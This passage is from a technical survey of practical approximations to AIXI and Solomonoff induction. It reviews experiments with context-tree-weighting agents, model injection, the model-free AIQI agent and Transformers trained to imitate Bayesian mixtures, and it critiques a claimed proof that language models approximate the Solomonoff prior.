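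The best possible score is that of a player who already knows the rules. AIXI would not know them at the start, and its score is unknown because nobody can compute its actions. The agent may have been far from AIXI during training, even where it ended up close to the optimum. The scores also leave out the reward lost during training, although AIXI maximises total reward over its lifetime. The scores do show that an agent using a mixture over a restricted class can learn small worlds with hidden states well enough to act on what it has learned.

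### What limited the agent

Veness and colleagues describe all the scores in the table as optimal or nearly optimal, but Extended Tiger seems to be an exception. If the penalty for standing up is no larger than the penalty for listening, the best policy averages a reward between 4.8 and 5.0 per step.

Search is the most likely cause. The fifth column comes from a simpler planner that uses the same model and the same number of simulations, but compares only first actions and chooses all later ones at random. In Extended Tiger it scored −0.97, about what an agent would get by always listening. Standing up has a very low estimated value under this planner because the random actions that follow may include opening the wrong door.

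The full search avoids this, but it looks only four steps ahead. Suppose one door leads by two reports. The agent can stand up, open the door and fill the remaining two steps, or it can listen once more and still open a door within the horizon. Listening again therefore appears to lose almost no reward, although in a longer game it delays all later rounds. An agent that waits for a lead of three earns between 3.9 and 4.0, which matches the measured 3.97. This explanation is inferred from the rules and the scores, without a record of the agent's actions.

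The trees themselves are deep enough for Tiger. Each step takes 11 bits, so 96 bits of context cover more than eight steps. Within eight reports, one door has led by two at some point in 99.6 per cent of cases.

Limited data matters most in Kuhn poker. The agent needed five million rounds, and better search would not have helped, because both planners earned the same. An advantage of 0.056 chips per round is hard to detect when the agent wins or loses one or two chips each round. Noughts and crosses also needed a lot of data, because the agent needs a separate context for each board position it has to tell apart. Veness and colleagues say the main difficulty in that game was learning not to make illegal moves.

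They also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents that learn from histories. U-Tree divides histories into states and splits a state when its parts lead to significantly different rewards. Active-LZ uses a prediction method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW equalled or beat both on every task for which results were available. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that an earlier version of the agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million steps, while Active-LZ was still short of the optimum after 100 million.

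The comparison is fair in experience but not in computation. MC-AIXI-CTW took more than ten seconds per action in Tiger, while the other agents act without search. Veness and colleagues had to implement U-Tree themselves, and they limited it to 50,000 steps per task because its tests for splits took so long.

### Partially observable Pac-Man

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the walls next to it and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and gets a rough signal of how near other food is. The game has about 10^60 hidden states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. In long corridors with nothing in sight, it sometimes moved erratically.

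The score rose with more training and with more simulations, so both data and search were limiting it. Exploration also lowered the score during training. With the same 500 simulations per action, the agent did better once random actions were switched off, though partly because it was then using a better model throughout. The class of trees may also have limited the score. A step of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so a tree of depth 96 covers fewer than four steps, and the search looked only four steps ahead. In an empty corridor, such an agent can't remember where it came from or plan as far as the next food.

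Veness and colleagues also mention that the agent did not chase ghosts after eating a power pill. This is weak evidence of a failure, because they list no reward for catching a ghost. They accept that the agent will do badly wherever a tree of limited depth predicts badly, and they think expecting it to cope with real images or sound is unrealistic.

Aslanides's AIXIjs (2016) is a set of JavaScript demonstrations that run in a web browser, where AIXI-like agents seek reward in small grid worlds. The agents include Thompson sampling, BayesExp and one that keeps only the best hypothesis. They also learn over small classes of environments and do not extend the range that a Bayesian agent can learn, but they let a user compare how different rules for learning and exploring behave in the same world.

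### Questions about the history as contexts

One way to enlarge the class is to replace the latest bits with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether the infection rate has recently risen. CTW works the same way with these answers as contexts. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built such an agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Its questions are formulas in a logical language.

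The main experiment simulates an epidemic among 1,133 people linked by 5,451 contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, but the agent sees only test results for some of the people. At each step it can do nothing, quarantine some share of the people with the most contacts, or vaccinate a group. Each person quarantined lowers the reward by 1 and each person vaccinated lowers it by 0.5. Positive tests lower it further.

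The agent started with 1,489 possible questions, too many for CTW. A selection procedure drew 500 random sets of eight questions each. Within a set, it dropped any question whose answer never affected whether a particular reward was likely. It then kept the questions that survived in most of the sets containing them. The Bayesian average is exact over the trees built from these questions, but the selection is not Bayesian. Any tree that needs a discarded question has zero weight, even if it would have predicted well.

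The agent's success depended on how the questions were selected. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues used a random forest, a standard method, the agent's reward did not improve with training and even fell. With their own procedure, the agent learned to end epidemics. U-Tree and another method that splits histories into states made no progress on the task, although they had the same questions to choose from.

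With a weak vaccine, the agent quarantined people almost all the time, which may have been optimal. With a stronger vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and earned more reward. But it kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses have no effect in this model. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the questions did not contain enough information to reveal this, so the error came from the class and more data of the same kind would not have helped. They also offered the selection procedure questions based on particle estimates of the hidden infections, but it selected none of them, probably because such estimates degrade when there are too many hidden variables.

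### Adding models during learning

If the class lacks a good model, someone can add one later. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, describe an agent called DynamicHedgeAIXI that accepts new models from a human operator while it is running. The difficulty is what weight to give a newcomer that made no predictions for the earlier data. Their rule treats it as if it had predicted that data exactly as well as the mixture did. Let L be the mixture's total log-loss on rewards so far, and ν the newcomer's prior weight. It then enters with weight

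ν × e^(−ηL)

where η is a learning rate. With η = 1 and old models whose weights initially added up to one, a newcomer with ν = 0.01 starts with about one per cent of the total weight, whenever it arrives. If it then gives each reward 1.1 times the probability that the old models give it, it outweighs them all after 49 steps. To limit computation, the agent can drop old models as new ones arrive, and a dropped model never returns.

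Yang-Zhao and colleagues call the agent the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. They report that it adapts quickly to better models in several tasks, including epidemic control. In one respect, though, it is further from AIXI than MC-AIXI-CTW is, because it leaves out the value of finding out which model is right. It estimates an action's value under each model, assuming that a fixed policy specific to that model chooses all later actions, and then averages the estimates.

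In the two-button example with two steps left, AIXI presses right first, for an expected total of 0.97. Suppose DynamicHedgeAIXI has the same two models, each paired with its optimal policy. It also values pressing right first at 0.97. But it values pressing left first at 0.45 + 1 under the generous model and 0.45 + 0.45 under the other, or 1.08 on average, so it presses left and learns nothing. The estimate of 1.08 is too high because it assumes that the agent will know which button to press after pressing left.

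### Predicting returns instead of percepts

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes AIQI, an agent that, unlike all those described so far, does not learn a model of its environment. Instead, it uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to predict the return of each possible action, meaning the discounted total reward over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small probability τ it chooses at random.

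The agent learns the return of an action only H steps later. AIQI therefore writes returns into its history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, so that it knows each return before predicting the next one in that history. It uses N separate mixtures in turn, one for each position in the cycle. It also rounds each return to one of M levels.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, one can choose these settings so that, with probability one, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best value still available. The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the mixtures contain the true distribution of the agent's own returns. That distribution depends on the agent's policy, and so on the mixtures themselves. Reflective oracles can again satisfy this condition, but no computer can run the resulting agent. The theorem also doesn't bound how long the agent takes to get within ε,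 and like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, it can hold for an agent that has already fallen into a trap.

AIQI can also fail when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for choosing action 1 at every step, 0.2 for starting with any other action, and 0 for starting with action 1 and then deviating. If the earlier agent completed the sequence in only one of every ten attempts that began with action 1, the average return from starting with action 1 was 0.1 before discounting. AIQI learns this value and starts with another action, so it gets 0.2 when it could have got 1. An agent with a model of the task could work out that completing the sequence gives a higher reward.

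Kim and Lee tested AIQI, with CTW as its return-predictor, against MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, with eight runs each. AIQI did better for the same computing time, since it needs no search. To keep the running time manageable, they stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps, although it needs about five million to play Kuhn poker well. They also gave it only 40 simulations per action on the grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500. MC-AIXI-CTW's weaker results therefore reflect limited data and search, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that it can reach the optimum with far more computation.

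The experiments do not test the theorem, because their settings are far from those it requires. For a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires returns over 149 steps, at least 2,000 levels, 226 mixtures and at most one random action in 2,000 steps. The experiments used returns over 2 to 12 steps, 9 or 13 levels, one mixture per step of the return, and at least one random action in 100 steps.

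## Experiments with neural networks trained to imitate the mixture

Context tree weighting can average over an enormous number of trees because the trees share their parts. Most classes of environments have no such shortcut. A neural network avoids computing the average by learning to predict sequences from many sources. Under ideal conditions, its predictions come to match those of the Bayesian mixture over these sources, although nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

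### Why log-loss leads to the mixture

Suppose we generate a million training sequences from the two candidates of the first section. For each sequence we pick candidate A with probability 1/4 or the coin with probability 3/4, and record four percepts. We give the network the percepts but not the candidate that produced them. About 169,800 sequences start with 1, 1, 1, with about 76,050 from A and 93,750 from the coin. The fourth percept is also a 1 in about 108,500 of the 169,800, or 63.9 per cent.

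After three percepts all these sequences look the same to the network, so it has to give the next 1 the same probability p in every case. Its average log-loss on the fourth percept is

−0.639 ln p − 0.361 ln(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.639. This is exactly the mixture's prediction after 1, 1, 1. The network never calculates a posterior, but A's share of the sequences that start this way is 0.448, which is A's posterior weight.

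In general, the expected log-loss of a predictor ρ over sequences of length n is

H_n(ξ) + D_n(ξ‖ρ)

The entropy H_n(ξ) measures how unpredictable the data are and is the same for every predictor. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero only if ρ gives every sequence the same probability as ξ.

After training, the network's weights stay fixed, so it adapts to a new sequence only through its memory of the symbols so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. In a review of their own earlier work, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such a network an "amortized" Bayesian predictor, because training does the heavy computation of Bayesian updating in advance.

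The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture, that training finds the right weights, and that data is unlimited. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the first two assumptions unrealistic. On a finite sample, a predictor achieves the lowest possible loss by memorising the sample and giving every other sequence probability zero. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all, while their 17-symbol alphabet allows about 10^315 sequences of 256 symbols. The predictions for a new sequence therefore depend on how the network generalises. The log-loss argument does not address generalisation, and Grau-Moya and colleagues studied it only by experiment.

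Grau-Moya and colleagues say in a footnote that if an approximation is accurate to within ε_t at step t, Solomonoff's bound increases by the sum of the ε_t. This is right for log-loss if the accuracy holds after every history. An excess loss of at most 0.01 bits per step would then add at most 2.56 bits over 256 steps. But training controls the excess loss only on average over the sources, and it can be far larger on a rare source.

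### Random programs as training data

A network can be trained to imitate the Solomonoff prior on sequences printed by random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues generated these sequences in BrainPhoque, their variant of a minimal programming language. Two of its seven instructions move a pointer along a row of 200 memory cells, two add or subtract 1 in the current cell, two mark the start and end of a loop, and one prints the cell's content, a number from 0 to 16. A program runs for at most 1,000 steps and prints at most 256 symbols. The generator draws an instruction only when the program reaches it, so the step limit also limits programs to 1,000 instructions.

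These limits favour fast programs. A program that needs more than about four steps per symbol runs out of time before it reaches symbol 256, so only faster programs contribute to the later positions in the data. If the output ends early, training counts the loss only up to that point. The target is therefore a normalised version of the cut-off prior, whose probabilities sum to one.

Only about one in 5,000 random programs prints anything irregular, which would be about 13,000 of the 64 million training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues fitted new instruction probabilities to these programs, which raised their share of the output from 0.02 to 2.5 per cent. They also proved, much as Sterkenburg had, that changing the probabilities in this way still gives the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. In their preprint, they had not yet trained the networks on the richer data.

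The experiments compared five architectures. Four were recurrent networks: a plain one, one with an added stack for storing symbols, one with an added tape, and the LSTM, which has gates that control what its memory keeps. The other was the Transformer, which looks back at all earlier symbols at each step and is the basis of today's language models. Each architecture came in three sizes. The recurrent networks ranged from one layer of 16 units to three layers of 128. The Transformers ranged from two layers, with each symbol represented by 16 numbers, to six layers, with 256 numbers per symbol.

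The main measure is cumulative regret, the network's total log-loss minus that of a predictor that uses the true source's probabilities. Even the exact mixture has some regret, because it has to infer the source from the data.

### Markov sources, where the right answer is known

The first type of data came from the prediction suffix trees of the previous section, up to 24 bits deep. Grau-Moya and colleagues drew the trees and their coins from the prior that context tree weighting (CTW) uses, so CTW is the exact mixture for these data, and no predictor can have a lower average log-loss.

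Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on 6,000 sequences of 256 bits. The largest Transformer matched CTW, with overlapping regret curves, and the largest LSTM came close. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst. Larger networks had lower regret in every architecture. For scale, CTW's regret over 256 bits is guaranteed to be at most 6 bits on a source without memory and 43 bits on a tree with eight contexts.

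This is the best evidence that training on log-loss can produce Bayesian predictions in practice. It doesn't show how the network arrives at them, since a network could match CTW without representing any trees. The average also depends heavily on simple sources. Half the trees drawn from this prior have no memory, and about 70 per cent look back at most two bits. Contexts of 11 bits or more determine only about one prediction in 2,000, and Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that their results for such contexts are less reliable.

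### Algorithmic tasks and program output

The second type of data came from 15 tasks at different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the memory they need. Checking whether a symbol appears an even number of times in a string takes only a fixed number of internal states. Reversing a string takes a stack, and multiplying binary numbers takes a tape. Earlier work had trained a separate network for each task, but here one network trained on all of them and had to infer the current task from the solved examples earlier in the sequence.

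The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin, even though the networks with a stack or a tape have the kinds of memory that many of the tasks require. Being easy to train apparently helps more than having the right memory.

For the third type of data, the output of random programs, nobody can calculate the exact mixture, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on its log-loss. They took the program that had generated each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits for each remaining instruction. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound.

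The program `+[.]` shows why the comparison is weak. It adds 1 to a cell and then prints the cell forever, so it outputs an endless run of 1s. Its four instructions count as 11.2 bits. The program `>+[.]` moves to the next cell first and then prints the same thing, but it counts as 14.0 bits. The mixture adds up the weights of all programs with this output, so its loss on the run is below 11.2 bits whichever program generated it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the limit loose, but consider it an achievement to beat it without knowing the program. The exact mixture also beats it without knowing the program, by an unknown amount.

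They also took the networks trained on program output and tested them on the other two types of data. The Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, with a small gain in accuracy, and the LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. The baseline for the Markov sources was a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. On sources without memory, this predictor's regret averages 113 bits over 256 symbols, while a rule that only counts 0s and 1s has a regret of at most 5 bits. The networks did transfer to some extent, but beating uniform guessing does not require a predictor as general as Solomonoff's.

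### Longer sequences than in training

When Grau-Moya and colleagues extended the test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after step 256, regardless of model size, and were often ten times worse than those of the other networks. The LSTMs performed best on the longer sequences for all three types of data.

An exact mixture does not have this problem. On a memoryless source, for example, the upper bound on CTW's regret rises by only one bit between steps 256 and 1,024. The log-loss argument covers only the positions that occur in training, so a network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still make arbitrary predictions from step 257 onwards. One likely cause of the Transformers' failure is that they use a separate numerical code for each position, and the codes for positions above 256 never appeared in training. An LSTM, by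 contrast, applies the same update at every step.

### From program output to human text

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. By the log-loss argument, the ideal predictor is a mixture over the processes that produced the text, weighted by how much of the text each produced rather than by 2^(−K(ν)). Grau-Moya and colleagues see this as an advantage in practice, because people's texts reflect the tasks people want solved and random programs usually do not. Genewein and colleagues suggest that such models may be among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

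If a language model is a Bayesian predictor, a prompt acts as evidence. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, a network is trained on coins of every bias, and a prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails makes it predict well for a coin that lands on heads 70 per cent of the time. Some prompt can prepare the network for any single task with positive prior weight, but no prompt can prepare it for a task that training excluded. A prompt usually can't prepare it for an even mix of two different tasks either, because a long prompt favours one of them.

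There is also evidence against the Bayesian account. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments by Falck and others, who found that leading language models systematically violate the martingale property. A Bayesian predictor must have this property if it treats the order of the data as irrelevant. For example, a learner that uses Laplace's rule and has seen three 1s in four bits gives a probability of 0.667 that the next bit is 1. Its following prediction will be 0.714 after a 1 and 0.571 after a 0, and the average of these, weighted by its own probabilities, is again 0.667.

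Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for perfectly trained networks. That is true, but it means that no test of an actual model could refute the theory. A better reply is that the property need not hold if order matters under some candidates. Under candidate A, which has a hidden state, the probability of a 1 is 0.811 immediately after 1, 1, 1, but 0.748 one step later if we average over the percept in between. Much text comes from sources like this, so a violation could come from reasonable hypotheses as well as from poor training.

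In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to compress several types of data. The networks did well on these types but generally transferred poorly to new ones, unlike large models. A good predictor ρ can compress data because arithmetic coding can store a sequence x in about −log₂ ρ(x) bits. Decompressing the file also requires the network, so Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues add the network's size to that of the compressed data. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes 2 megabytes, so it can't save space on a 1-megabyte file. On this measure, their small networks beat standard compression programs, while very large models do worse.

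### A claimed proof about language models

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the model's predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction.

Wan and Mei's proof uses arithmetic coding. For any string x, they build programs from the trained model, the compressed form of x, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. Each program restores x and then uses the model to continue it. They give each program the weight 2^(−length) and call the sum of these weights over all seeds M̄(x). M(x) is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with x, including these, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). A lower loss on x means a shorter compressed form and a larger M̄(x), so they conclude that M̄ approaches M as the loss falls.

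The inequality is correct, but it holds for every computable predictor, including one that gives each bit probability one half. A lower bound on M can also rise without ever getting close to M. A trained model gives each bit of its diagonal sequence a probability of at most one half, so M̄ is at most about 2^(−n) after n bits. M stays above a fixed positive number because a single program prints the whole sequence. The ratio of M̄ to M therefore falls to zero, however well the model was trained.

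Wan and Mei also build the model's weights into the universal machine, so the weights don't count toward program length. If the machine were chosen in advance, a model with 3 billion 16-bit weights would add as many as 48 billion bits to every program. Sterkenburg's objection to choosing the machine to suit the predictor applies here.

Their second theorem is about predictions. For a model P and a long context of t tokens, it states that

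M(next token | context) ≈ M̄(next token | context) ≈ t² / (4(t + 1)²) × P(next token | context)

The first step doesn't follow from M̄ ≤ M, because a prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. If M gives the context a probability of 0.4 and the context followed by a 1 a probability of 0.1, it predicts the 1 with probability 0.25. M̄ could give the same strings lower probabilities, 0.1 and 0.09, and predict the 1 with probability 0.9. Wan and Mei give no limit on this error.

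The second step holds almost by definition, because M̄ consists of codes built from P's own probabilities. The factor of about 1/4 arises because Wan and Mei's formula for the compressed length adds two bits per token. They remove this factor by rescaling the predictions, but the extra bits also make M̄ itself tiny. A thousand tokens that the model predicts with certainty would still take 2,000 bits, although arithmetic coding of the whole string at once needs only a few.

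They then apply Solomonoff's bound to language models to explain in-context learning and the benefits of larger models. But the bound is proved for M, and it applies to a language model only if the distance between the model and M is also bounded.

The experiments test a method for choosing examples to put in a prompt. Wan and Mei reason that the examples the model predicts worst should help it most. In three text-classification tasks, they compared ten examples to whose correct labels the model assigned a low probability with ten to whose correct labels it assigned a high probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the high-probability examples and then with the low-probability ones.

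| Model | Spam | Emotions | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion weights | 76.6 → 90.1 | 55.2 → 56.0 | 71.4 → 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 92.7 → 94.6 | 57.6 → 57.7 | 77.1 → 80.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 64.9 → 73.2 | 36.4 → 41.9 | 46.0 → 47.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.2 → 85.6 | 53.0 → 53.2 | 74.5 → 76.9 |

The unlikely examples did better in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.1 and 13.5 percentage points. The table includes no randomly chosen examples, so the unlikely ones may have helped or the likely ones may have been unusually poor. Many theories of learning predict that surprising examples are more informative. The result may be useful for writing prompts, but it does not measure how close a language model is to the Solomonoff prior.

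### Measuring the distance from the mixture

With Markov sources, one can directly estimate the network's divergence from the mixture, D_n(ξ‖ρ), by running the network and CTW on the same sequences drawn from the prior. Subtracting CTW's log-loss from the network's cancels the entropy, and the average difference is the estimate. If the difference has a standard deviation of one bit across sequences, 6,000 sequences determine the average to within about 0.025 bits.

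That is accurate enough to judge the network's average performance, but it is little help in judging performance on rare sources. For a source with prior weight 2^(−20) in a countable class and a divergence of 0.025 bits, the bound for single environments in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* allows a total squared error of nearly 29,000, far above the maximum possible error of 512 over 256 steps. The test would probably not detect a large error on such a source, which has a 0.6 per cent chance of appearing among 6,000 sequences. A source with weight 2^(−30) has only a 6 per cent chance of appearing even once among 64 million training sequences.

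A tester who suspects a particular source can generate sequences from it and measure the error there. Grau-Moya and colleagues did something similar when they broke down their results by tree depth and program length, and found that regret was higher on the output of longer programs. But a tester can check only a limited number of sources this way, and the failure may be in one that nobody thought of.

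For program output, even the average distance between the networks and the mixture is unknown. If a network's loss were above the upper limit on the mixture's loss, its distance from the mixture would be at least the difference. All the networks had losses below that limit, so the comparison gives no minimum distance. In principle one could calculate the mixture for the cut-off programs, but there are already 13.8 billion strings of 12 instructions.

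For the full Solomonoff prior, a network's expected log-loss is an upper bound on the divergence, because entropy can't be negative. Estimating the divergence closely would require upper bounds that converge to the prior probabilities, and no algorithm can compute these.
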